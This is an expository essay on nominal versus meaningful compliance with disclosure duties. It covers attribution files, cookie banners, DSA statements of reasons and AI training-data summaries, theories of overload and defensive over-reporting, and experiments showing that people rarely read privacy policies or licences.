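# Meaningful and Nominal Compliance with Disclosure Duties at Scale

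## What it means to comply in name only

A disclosure duty is a legal, contractual or licence requirement to publish information, give notice, ask consent or give credit. Lawmakers have relied on such duties for more than a century. In the United States, Congress required accurate labelling of food ingredients in 1906, after journalists described filthy conditions in meatpacking plants, and in 1933 and 1934 it required companies that sold stock to the public to report their earnings and liabilities. Similar duties now apply to mortgages, medical treatment, campaign donations and the handling of personal data. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) trace these laws to an imbalance of information. A manufacturer, hospital or government agency always has information about its own products and practices that outsiders lack, and it has strong reasons to keep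 much of it private. A disclosure duty forces some of that information out but, unlike a safety standard, does not specify what the discloser (the person or firm that owes the duty) must do differently. Lawmakers leave that to the pressure that informed readers may exert.

Some of these duties are small and old-fashioned. Most programs contain open-source code, which anyone may reuse if they credit its authors. The company that ships the program usually does this in an attribution notice, a long text file bundled with the product that names the authors and reproduces their licence terms. Websites use cookie banners to ask visitors for permission to store tracking files on their devices. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires websites to ask, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, the EU's general law on the use and movement of personal data, sets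 the standard for valid consent.

When an online platform removes a European user's post, it must send the user a statement of reasons, which records what it did and on what ground. This duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that sets common rules for digital services across the EU and heavier duties for very large platforms (EU Retail Platform, *The Digital Services Act*, 2025). AI developers publish model cards, which are short structured documents on a model's uses, training, tests and limits. Leading laboratories call their longer reports system cards. Developers began writing model cards before any law required it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission. It requires developers to document much of the same information for general-purpose AI models,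 which can do many different tasks, as large language models can. Developers must also publish a training-data summary, which describes the content they used to train the model.

A discloser can meet duties like these without informing anyone. Weinberg (2024) imagines a developer who trains a model on billions of web pages and captioned images, then releases it with a text file that lists all three billion or so sources, one line each. Weinberg grants that this is attribution "in a literal sense" and asks whether it is attribution "in a meaningful sense". The two phrases mark the difference between nominal and meaningful compliance. Nominal compliance meets the wording of a duty but leaves its intended readers no better informed and no better able to act. Meaningful compliance meets the duty in a way that lets at least one intended reader find, understand and use what the discloser has published.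 A safety record that nobody has opened yet may still be meaningful, provided that someone who needed it could find and understand it.

### From publication to changed conduct

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the standard account of how disclosure is supposed to work. It compares eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen of them American, and describes an "action cycle" with three main steps. First, the discloser publishes the information. Then a reader finds it, understands it and acts on it, for instance by buying something else. Finally, the discloser notices and changes its conduct.

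Los Angeles County's restaurant grades illustrate the steps. An inspector scores each kitchen on a 100-point checklist, deducting points for problems such as rodent droppings or unwashed hands, and the restaurant must post the resulting A, B or C in its window. Diners see the card at the door, know from school what a C means, and may decide to eat somewhere else. The county hopes that owners who lose customers will clean their kitchens. If the county put the same grades only in an online database, it would publish just as much information, but diners would have to know that the database existed and remember to check it before dinner. Fung and colleagues expect fewer people to do so.

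They name three conditions that decide whether information affects a reader's choices. The information must be valuable for something the reader already wants, and the reader must be able to understand it. It must also fit the reader's routines by arriving in a usable format at the time and place of the decision. Information has little value to a reader who has no choice to make. For example, a warning label on a workplace chemical does little for a worker who can neither change jobs nor persuade the manager to buy a different chemical.

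People who act on a disclosure may still not act as lawmakers intended. Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have effects, meaning they change what people do, from policies that are effective, meaning the change serves the policy's aim. If a label leads a shopper to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the disclosure has changed the shopper's behaviour without improving their heart health.

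Nominal compliance stops at the first step, making the text public. Meaningful compliance carries the information to the point where some reader could act on it, and what happens after that is partly outside the discloser's control. A firm can therefore comply meaningfully with a duty that achieves nothing, because readers have no alternative to choose or do not care. Disclosers also often anticipate how readers will respond, so the prospect of exposure can change their conduct before there is anything to read. Food companies, for example, brought out healthier product lines before nutrition labels became compulsory. Judging a disclosure law by counting readers can miss this effect.

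### How scale breaks the chain

These duties were all workable when disclosures were few and short. Large numbers of disclosures undermine them in three ways, and the remedies differ.

The document may be too long. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider describe an "overload problem," in which one disclosure holds more than its reader can take in. Weinberg's three-billion-line file is an extreme case. It contains the line that matters to a particular author, but that author will not find it by reading, so the chain breaks between publication and discovery. A long document may still be written in good faith, because where the law punishes only omission, the cautious course is to disclose everything, relevant or not. This is known as over-reporting.

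The reader may also face too many documents, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the "accumulation problem". A person who sees cookie banners all day will click them away unread, even if each is clear and only two sentences long. No single website caused this problem or can fix it. Shortening documents does not reliably help either. A company that splits a forty-page privacy policy into brief notices, each shown at the moment of choice, reduces overload but adds to accumulation.

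Finally, there may be too many disclosures for any authority to check, so that from the moment of publication nobody knows whether the information is true. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since the late 1980s. According to *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a later chapter of *Full Disclosure*, regulators collected the reports, added up the numbers and issued annual summaries, but had no strategy for making sure that firms reported accurately or at all. There was no systematic audit, and Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Transparency Policies* that "no one knows for sure how accurate or complete that data is." The DSA risks the same problem on a larger scale, because a platform owes a statement of reasons for each restriction, and the number of statements grows with every post it takes down.

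The number of documents is only part of why checking is difficult, though. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that someone who can only query a finished AI model cannot find out whether the people behind its training data consented, or whether the developer has reported their pay correctly. Even one such document would be hard to verify, and with hundreds, regulators will probably depend on complaints from insiders who happen to know that a statement is wrong.

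### Nominal compliance, breach and falsehood

A company complies nominally with a disclosure duty when it provides a true and complete document that nobody can use. Suppose a company sells a program built from four hundred open-source components whose licences require a credit list. It could ship a complete and correct list that runs to thousands of pages, has no index and sits in a folder that customers never open. Court orders and audits do little about such a list, though they can deal with other failures. If the company ships no list, it is in open breach of the licences, which anyone who looks for the list can prove, and a court can order it to supply one. If the list credits the wrong authors, the false disclosure is harder to catch because somebody has to compare the list with the code, but an audit can expose it.

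Whether compliance is only nominal depends on how the duty is worded. All six Creative Commons licences, which authors use to share texts, images and other works, require "appropriate credit". Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) quotes the clause that lets a reuser give this credit "in any reasonable manner". Weinberg observes that the licence defines credit mostly by the information it contains and hardly at all by its form. He leaves open whether the three-billion-line file would satisfy the requirement.

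EU law goes further in requiring disclosures that the reader can understand and use. *Article 12* of the GDPR requires information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Article 17 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, lists the required contents of a statement of reasons: the restriction and its duration, the facts behind the decision, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and the user's options for redress. The statement must also be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible and allow the user to exercise those options effectively.

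An empty notice arguably breaches a clause like that. Suppose a platform fills in every field but always gives "violation of our terms" as the explanation. It has sent the right number of notices in the right format, so it looks compliant to anyone who only counts them, but a lawyer could argue that it has failed to comply with Article 17 at all. Until a regulator or court takes up the question, outsiders who examine such notices can show that they are uninformative but can seldom settle whether they are also unlawful.

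The penalties in the AI Act draw a similar line between silence and falsehood, though not very sharply. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringement. It mentions "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in the clause on replies to the Commission's requests. A false statement in a published training-data summary would presumably have to count as an infringement of the duty to publish the summary. A vague summary is a harder case, because the Act requires only that it be "sufficiently detailed".

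Sometimes compliance is nominal because of how lawmakers wrote the law. Shen and colleagues describe a "specification gap" between what a disclosure law is supposed to achieve and what it requires people to disclose. They distinguish documentation about a dataset, such as its size, its sources and whether it includes personal information, from access to the dataset, which at its most limited means a yes-or-no answer about whether it contains a particular document. California's AB 2013 requires documentation, in the form of high-level summaries of training data that developers of generative AI must post. A novelist could read an honest and thorough summary and still not learn whether one of her books went into a model. The developer would have complied in good faith, but for her the compliance is nominal, and only a different law could change that.

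### Who the disclosure is for

The novelist's case depends on which reader the law is supposed to serve, and disclosure laws are often meant to serve several. Article 53 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 53*) requires three disclosures. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to have "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. And they must publish the training-data summary. The article doesn't specify a reader for the summary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* emphasizes rightsholders, who are supposed to learn from it what types of content the developer used and how far it kept to the conditions for lawful text and data mining.

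The technical documentation is not nominal merely because the public will never see it, since its intended reader is a regulator who can read and use it. Under the DSA, by contrast, one record goes to several audiences. The user receives the statement of reasons, and a copy without personal details goes into a public database that anyone, including researchers, can search and download, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The same text can therefore be nominal to the user but meaningful to a researcher, because a stock phrase that gives the user no information about a deleted post may still help the researcher count removals by category.

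Some readers of disclosures are machines. Since July 2025 the EU has prescribed machine-readable templates for platforms' periodic content moderation reports, so that a program can compare reports that used to come in widely different formats. Machine reading can also make very long documents useful. Creative Commons acknowledges that a long list of links or filenames "could be useful for other developers" without being comprehensible to other users, and an author who could never read Weinberg's file might search it for a web address in a second. Often the machine serves an intermediary, meaning a journalist, researcher, rating body or program that reads disclosures on behalf of others. In the 1990s, for instance, two computer specialists and a community organizer trained in toxicology built Scorecard, a website that turned the American factory reports into maps and rankings that residents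 could look up by postcode.

The chance that some expert or program might one day use an unreadable disclosure does not always excuse it. The duty must exist to inform that kind of reader. If open-source authors want credit from the people who use their software, a file that only a licence-scanning program will ever open does not provide it, however well the program can parse the file.

### What each kind of evidence can show

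Researchers have studied different parts of the chain by different methods. Theoretical work on attention and incentives explains why readers give up and why disclosers publish too much, but not how often either happens. Experiments measure whether people read a disclosure, understand it and choose differently, though often in a setting where it gets more attention than it would in ordinary life. Audits of credit lists, consent banners, removal notices and AI documents establish what disclosers publish, how complete it is and occasionally whether it is true, but any effect on readers has to be inferred. Studies that compare conduct before and after a disclosure law took effect give the most direct evidence on the last step, although they may not show whether readers caused the change or disclosers acted before anyone read the disclosures.

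## Why disclosures lose meaning as they multiply

Scholars disagree about why disclosures stop informing people. Some point to readers, who have limited attention. Others point to disclosers, who may publish too much out of caution or come to treat the paperwork as their whole duty. Some economists doubt that lawmakers need to compel disclosure at all, because sellers with good news will volunteer it and buyers will assume the worst about sellers who stay silent.

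### A shared stock of attention

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload from accumulation and regard accumulation as the problem that no drafter can solve. They treat people's attention as a shared resource, like common grazing land. Every lawmaker who writes a new disclosure duty uses up a little of it, leaving less for existing duties. Nobody counts the loss because each lawmaker looks at one problem at a time.

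Ben-Shahar's example is the American mortgage. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, tried to simplify the disclosures that borrowers receive. It tested new templates in experiments and produced a much better form. But a borrower signing a loan gets at least fifty forms, easily more than a hundred pages, and the Bureau's is only one of them. Other statutes require the rest, to alert the borrower to matters such as insurance, tax and fraud, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total. Ben-Shahar argues that weighing the costs and benefits of each form separately does not help, because a form can easily pass that test and still go unread.

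McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American would need 244 hours a year, with a range of 181 to 304, to read the privacy policy of every website he or she visited, once each year. That is 40 minutes a day, when Americans were spending about 72 minutes a day online. The policies of 75 of the most popular websites ran from 144 words to 7,669, and McDonald and Cranor settled on a typical length of about 2,500. At 250 words a minute, a usual speed for someone with a high-school education, one policy takes ten minutes. The audience-measurement firm Nielsen counted the different sites that people visited in a month but not in a year, so McDonald and Cranor multiplied the monthly figure by twelve and then by about 0.7 to allow for repeat visits, which gave 1,462 sites.

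Few people read privacy policies word for word, so McDonald and Cranor also ran an online study in which 212 participants had to find a company's street address, always in the last few lines of its policy. This took about six minutes, and at that rate skimming a year's policies would take 154 hours.

The number of websites is the weak part of the estimate, since McDonald and Cranor knew of no study that had measured it. But the conclusion would hold even if the true number were half as large, because reading the policies would still take 122 hours a year. Shorter policies would not solve the problem either. If every site cut its policy to a one-minute read, reading them all would still take about 24 hours a year. The estimate does not show whether anyone needs to read all 1,462. A sensible person might read the policies of a bank and a health app and skip the others, or leave the reading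 to somebody else.

Ben-Shahar recommends relying on intermediaries, up to a point. He accepts that they digest complex information and give useful advice, but he calls them "largely substitutes for, not complements to, mandated disclosure," and adds that they don't need the mandates for their work. If so, a disclosure duty adds nothing useful, whether or not a good intermediary exists.

A magazine that wants to compare toasters can buy twenty and test them, but intermediaries need mandatory disclosure for facts that only the discloser holds. Scorecard, a website that ranked American factories by their toxic emissions, relied on reports that federal law required the factories to file, and its founders could not have measured thousands of smokestacks themselves. Intermediaries that rely on what firms choose to release get a selective picture. A critic writing in The Regulatory Review points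 out that drug companies sometimes bury adverse trial results and that some businesses pay people to write their online reviews.

In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, hoped that private certifiers such as TRUSTe would vet privacy policies for users. McDonald and Cranor cite a study which found that companies with the TRUSTe seal typically offered less protective policies than companies without it. An intermediary can replace a disclosure duty, then, only when it can observe the relevant fact without the firm's disclosure and has no reason to rate the firm too favorably. Otherwise the intermediary needs the duty too.

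### When the law punishes only omission

Excessive disclosure would do harm even if readers had unlimited time. A warning is useful because it distinguishes the products that carry it from those that do not, so readers learn less from it as more products carry it.

Suppose that 1% of products are hazardous, and that warnings appear on 95% of the hazardous ones and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 products, 100 are hazardous and 95 of those have a warning. Of the 9,900 safe products, 198 also have one. A product with a warning therefore has a 95 in 293, or 32%, chance of being hazardous, while a product without one is hazardous about once in 2,000 times. If nervous manufacturers put warnings on 20% of safe products instead, there are 2,075 warnings and the chance that a product with one is hazardous falls to under 5%. If every product has a warning, the chance is 1%, the same as before the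 shopper looked at the label.

Each manufacturer still has good reason to add the warning. Leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, whereas a needless one costs almost nothing and injures nobody who could sue. (Some American food companies went further when sesame labelling became compulsory, and added sesame to their recipes so that they could declare it.)

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) models this incentive mathematically for banks. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they think a customer may be laundering money. The law deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn the rule and stay just inside it. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transfer that prosecutors later show to be laundering, but a bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. One bank mistakenly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority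 leader.

The model has one transaction, one bank and one government. Both sides know roughly how common laundering is. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, and if it does, it gets a high or low signal that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. A report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is, so the government learns only whether the bank filed one. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

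A small fine fails because the bank would rather risk paying it than spend money on monitoring. With a very large fine the bank monitors, but it also starts to report transactions that look innocent, since even those have a slight chance of being laundering. It does so once the fine exceeds

c / (q × I)

where c is the cost of filing a report, q is the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering after all, and I is the chance that the government would uncover it without a report.

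In an invented example, one transaction in ten is laundering, and the bank's signal is right nine times in ten. A transaction with a high signal is then laundering 50% of the time, and one with a low signal about 1.2% of the time. Monitoring costs $50 and filing a report costs $100. The government investigates hard enough to uncover 82% of the laundering banks report and 2% of the laundering they don't.

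With these figures, any fine between about $38,000 and $410,000 works as intended. The bank reports the 18% of transactions that look suspicious, and the government catches 74% of all laundering. Above $410,000 the bank reports every transaction, so the government can no longer tell which ones look suspicious and has to investigate them all equally. In the model, the effort worth spending on a case is proportional to the chance that it is laundering, so the government's success rate drops from 82% on cases with a one-in-two chance to about 16% on cases with a one-in-ten chance. It then catches 16% of laundering, the same share as if the bank had reported nothing, even though the bank has paid to file all the reports.

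Several of Takáts's conclusions run against what regulators would usually expect. Fines for failing to report should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more anyway, which already puts more pressure on banks. Charging banks a fee for each report can improve the system, since every extra report dilutes the others and the fee makes the bank pay for that. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole and keep the incentive. If filing is too cheap compared with monitoring, no fine works, because any fine that gets the bank to monitor also gets it to report everything. Takáts expected technology to lower reporting costs and recommended introducing or raising fees in response.

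He compared the model with American figures up to 2004. Fines and restitution in laundering cases rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. In 2002 FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, levied $0.1 million for failures to file, and in 2004 it levied $35 million. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly moved. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", meaning that banks filed reports to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected a crime.

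All of this fits the model, but the evidence is only a handful of annual totals. Prosecutors may have brought fewer laundering cases for reasons unrelated to the reports, and the totals don't show whether a typical report had become less useful. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses much better data from Italy, where the authorities record both the number and the quality of each bank's reports. It compares banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had no inspection over the same period. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports.

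The Italian result is consistent with Takáts, who also expected pressure to improve reporting up to a point, but it suggests that point may be further off than he feared, at least when the pressure comes from inspectors. An inspector who goes through a bank's files can object to sloppy reports as well as missing ones, whereas a fine only for missing reports gives the bank no reason to care about sloppy ones. Most disclosure duties work more like the fine than the inspection. Takáts thought the same forces might affect company accounts and cited, only as a hint, research that the average annual report of a Fortune 500 firm grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000.

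### When the form becomes the proof

In Takáts's account, the bank buries what it knows, whereas the sociologist Lauren Edelman described firms that respond to a law by building something visible, such as an office or a procedure, which courts later mistake for compliance. Her theory grew out of American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it, and no statute required employers to set up any particular department or process. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman followed the personnel practices of 52 organisations and found that formal grievance procedures for non-union staff spread after the civil rights laws, because the laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate.

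*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) builds on Edelman's account of employment discrimination law. A legislature passes a law that is vague or mostly prescribes procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers decide what it requires, and because their job is to protect the employer, they read it as a risk of being sued. They respond with policies, training, complaint procedures and paper trails, which colleagues at other firms copy. Disputes then go through these internal channels, where the firm's own staff apply the law. Judges first mention these structures in their opinions, then treat them as relevant evidence, and finally accept their mere presence as a sign that the employer did not discriminate. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates shape what the law means.

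*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It recorded whether the judge mentioned the employer's compliance structures, considered them relevant, or inferred from them that there had been no discrimination without asking whether they worked. Judges drew this inference increasingly often over the period. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motives.

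Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to study who won. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the structures without examining them, and this association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. But this is a correlation. Some employers with good procedures probably did treat people fairly, and a judge who has already decided for the employer may cite the anti-harassment policy to help justify the ruling.

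Some compliance structures do have an effect. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that agreements that set hiring and promotion goals, and held the organisation to them, increased the number of women and minority managers, while common measures such as diversity training did little. The difference seems to be whether anyone outside the organisation checks the result.

None of these cases concerns disclosure itself, but the theory carries over fairly naturally. A published document is a symbol that takes even less effort to create than a grievance office, and a regulator who cannot observe how a company handles data has to judge it by other evidence. Waldman argues that privacy rules such as the GDPR leave key terms open and require a great deal of process, so companies can offer privacy policies, impact assessments, audits and training as evidence of protection. In an interview for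 Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), he called these "really just window dressing".

Waldman's evidence comes mostly from people in the privacy industry. He interviewed privacy officers, engineers, lawyers and compliance software vendors, sent out a survey, attended industry conferences and product demonstrations, and read the blogs and journals that privacy professionals write for each other. His later book *Industry Unbound* rests on nearly four years of such work. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, the book shows companies restricting their privacy staff and steering their work towards collecting more data. Waldman does not think these people are cynics. He told TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, that the problem is the corporate structures that co-opt them.

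Unlike audits of published documents, interviews can show how someone inside a firm interprets a vague rule, which goals take priority when they conflict, and how a sincere effort to protect users is reduced to a checklist by the time it reaches the engineers. But Waldman's interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, because he found some subjects through referrals from other subjects, and people who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse. He also read what the profession writes for its own members, partly because he worried that respondents would give answers that made them look good.

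Whom researchers interview also affects what they find. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two legal scholars whose work Waldman discusses, interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. These officers said that the law was only a minimum and that companies were stewards of people's data. Waldman talked to engineers, who said they made privacy decisions case by case and often put speed first. Both accounts could be true of the same company.

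Above all, interviews do not show whether users would be worse off without the paperwork. A privacy lawyer made this objection to Axios, calling it "a false conclusion" that impact assessments don't work. An assessment that staff fill in mechanically may still stop one bad product in ten. Testing this would require comparing products that went through an assessment with similar products that did not. Even Waldman describes the process in privacy law as incomplete and reversible, and proposes reforms to the law and to the FTC.

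### Whether sellers would disclose unasked

If duties produce so much clutter, lawmakers might do better to drop them and let firms publish what they like. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that this could work well. Imagine products whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, sold by people who can prove their quality at no cost, to buyers who pay whatever quality they expect. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers expect 50 and pay 50, so any seller whose product is worth more than 50 does better by proving it. Buyers then realise that the remaining silent sellers average only 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and the average among the silent drops to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. On this view the law needs to punish lies but need not require disclosure,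 because competition leads sellers to disclose anyway.

The argument holds only if sellers can prove what they say at no cost. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, agree on what counts as good, notice when a seller says nothing, and assume the worst when one does.

Relaxing these conditions even a little stops the process early. If proof costs 10, a seller of quality 20 earns 10 whether or not they disclose, so sellers below 20 stay silent. Or suppose that half the buyers overlook the silence and still assume average quality, and that the price settles midway between their valuation and that of the sceptical half. Then sellers below about 33 do better by staying silent, at the expense of the inattentive buyers.

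Early privacy policies are a fair test of whether companies disclose voluntarily, because the FTC had left the matter to industry. According to a report it commissioned in 1998, 92% of American commercial websites collected some kind of data, but only 14% gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. Visitors evidently did not punish the others. McDonald and Cranor's account suggests why companies stayed silent. Visitors could not check a website's claims, and a company that published a policy could face FTC action for breaking it, while a company without one was usually safe. More companies posted policies in later years, but under the threat of legislation.

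The unravelling argument against disclosure duties holds that sellers will disclose voluntarily because buyers assume the worst about anything left out. This only works if buyers read closely enough to notice omissions, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider want to abandon the duties because hardly anyone reads that closely. A person who cannot get through 1,462 privacy policies will not notice what the 900th leaves out. Voluntary disclosure therefore fails under the same conditions as compulsory disclosure, except where there are few sellers or a careful intermediary notices the omissions.

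### Whether to abandon the duties

Ben-Shahar writes that if disclosure could work, it would be working by now, since able people have spent decades trying every format they could think of. Asked what should replace disclosure, he and Schneider answered in The Regulatory Review that nothing necessarily needs to replace something that doesn't work.

Their critics accept much of the evidence but dispute what follows from it. One of them, a self-described "unrepentant" believer in disclosure who replied in the same series at The Regulatory Review, complains that the book passes over successes such as fuel economy figures for cars, greenhouse gas reporting, the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, and the certified accounts that listed companies must publish. The critic adds that a firm required to report its performance must first measure it, and may decide to improve before any outsider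 reads the number.

The list is mixed and includes no measurements. Manufacturers seek the Energy Star label voluntarily, so it is weak evidence about compulsory disclosure. Two of the reply's other examples, passports and tax returns, go to officials whose job is to process them. In the remaining cases, either the reader gets a single figure at the moment of purchase, as diners do with a restaurant's hygiene grade, or a professional reads the document because money depends on it. Very few of the fifty forms in a mortgage closing meet either description.

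Radin's (2014) central objection in *Less Than I Wanted To Know* is that the book lumps government mandates together with boilerplate that companies write for themselves. For example, the book reproduces the long scroll of iTunes terms and conditions, much of which Apple's lawyers wrote to protect Apple. She argues that many mandates exist because firms left to design their own fine print took advantage of the fact that nobody reads it. Repealing the mandates would leave the fine print in place, and the same tired readers would have to deal with it on their own. McDonald and Cranor's estimate of 244 hours for reading privacy policies supports her, since most of that time would have gone on text that companies published under industry self-regulation. Repealing disclosure laws would have removed rather little of that text.

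Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book describes people as averse to decisions and burdened by disclosures. The critic who raised the problem of buried drug trials also argues that the burden comes from the decisions themselves, not the disclosures. Someone who has to choose among thirty prescription drug plans, without knowing what illnesses they will have, would be no happier if the brochures disappeared.

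In one case Ben-Shahar and Schneider discuss, a Ms. Castellana drove away in a new car before the dealer had found a lender, in what the trade calls a yo-yo sale. The dealer later reneged. Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame an incomprehensible disclosure, among other things. The critic blames the law for letting dealers hand over cars before financing exists, a practice that would trap buyers whatever the form said. On this view, legislators should ban the practice, and a disclosure duty does harm mainly by letting them believe they have already dealt with it.

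This seems the strongest reply, although it concedes a lot. Lawmakers who know which practice they want to stop can usually stop it more reliably by banning it than by requiring firms to disclose it to the victims. Disclosure is more attractive when lawmakers don't yet know, or when people reasonably want different things. Both sides also agree that disclosure alone should not change anyone's legal rights. Firms would then gain no immunity by publishing warnings, and would have less reason to publish so many.

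In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb objects to a general verdict on disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider show that disclosure is bad at instructing people, that is, at giving them facts to reason with. But some disclosures are meant only to influence people, by setting off a quick reaction that pushes their behaviour in one direction. The argument about unread text does not apply to these, though Bubb has other criticisms of them. He thinks a presumption against all disclosure risks mirroring the mistake of the advocates of "nudging", who favour light-touch tools such as disclosure and presume against any rule that limits people's choices. He would rather researchers test which disclosures work.

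## Experiments on whether people read, understand and act

Researchers have run many of the tests that Bubb asked for. They show people a privacy policy, a cookie banner or a label, vary one feature, and record what people read, understand and do. Hardly anyone reads the terms when signing up for a service. Moving a button can have a much larger effect than rewriting the terms, which changes little.

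### How many people read

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that the researchers had invented. The front page let students accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. The others opened the policy, which takes about half an hour to read, and spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All the students had to view the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to pass users' data to the National Security Agency and to employers, and required users to give it their first-born child. 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these planted clauses.

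*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, because older adults generally express more concern about privacy. Almost 78% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney. Elsewhere in the survey, participants reported spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined, but those who opened NameDrop's policy typically closed it after 24 seconds.

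Participants in both experiments had little at stake. The researchers told the older participants that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, and a survey company was paying them for their time. People may take more care with a bank's terms. The researchers also inferred how many participants missed a clause, by asking them to describe any concerns and counting who mentioned it. Only four of the older participants mentioned the kidney, although 83 rejected the terms, so a few may have noticed the clause without writing about it. There cannot have been many, since half of the participants left the page within 32 seconds.

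Records of real shopping also show that few people read licence terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used the browsing histories of a panel of American households for January 2007 to study visits to 66 software companies that let shoppers read the licence before buying without requiring them to click through it. In 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, shoppers opened a licence 55 times. Half of those who opened one, at sellers and providers of free software alike, closed it within 29 seconds. The average licence at the sellers takes eight or ten minutes to read. Of 3,534 shoppers who reached the checkout, six had opened the licence. The published version, by Bakos and colleagues, extended the sample to 90 companies and 48,154 monthly visitors and found one or two readers in every thousand shoppers.

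Bakos and colleagues tested an argument that American courts and economists had often used against regulating fine print. The argument is that most buyers need not read the terms, because a seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers must offer everyone terms good enough to keep the readers. The number of readers needed depends on how much good terms cost the seller. Suppose a program sells for $100, copies cost nothing to make, and a fair licence would include technical support that costs the seller $20 per customer. With 1,000 customers, the fair licence earns the seller $80,000. An unfair licence earns $100 from each customer who doesn't read it and nothing from the readers, who don't buy. The seller therefore earns more from the fair licence only if more than 200 of the 1,000 customers read.

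The $20 is roughly what Bakos and colleagues estimated from the prices that software companies charged for support. With two readers in a thousand, the seller earns $99,800 from the unfair licence. The seller would therefore make a concession to keep those readers only if it cost less than about 0.2% of the price.

They also checked whether shoppers might learn about licences from somebody else. They looked for visits to pages that discussed licence terms on 25 popular consumer and technology sites, and found three among 148,552 shopping sessions.

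Not reading is partly a sensible decision. Shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the program was free, which suggests that they relied on the reputation of larger firms. Marotta-Wurgler used similar browsing data in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* and found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms heavily favoured the seller as when they did not.

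Length may matter more than prominence. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment in which nearly 80% of people who saw only a checkbox and a link agreed without following the link. A second group saw the 451-word statement itself and spent close to a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it. This is some reason to expect that short, well-designed notices would do better.

### Simpler notices and privacy labels

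Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, a colleague at the University of Chicago Law School, tested that expectation in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). They hired a market research firm to run an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, respondents saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. Some versions followed the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples, active verbs and readable type, and others ignored them. Ben-Shahar was already a known critic of disclosure, so the two circulated their design to colleagues before collecting data, in case readers distrusted a result that agreed with him.

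The notice's format had little or no effect on what respondents understood, what they expected their rights to be, or how much they revealed. The notice warned that the researchers would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, Chilton reported that respondents "were very pleased with our policy", and that people who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too.

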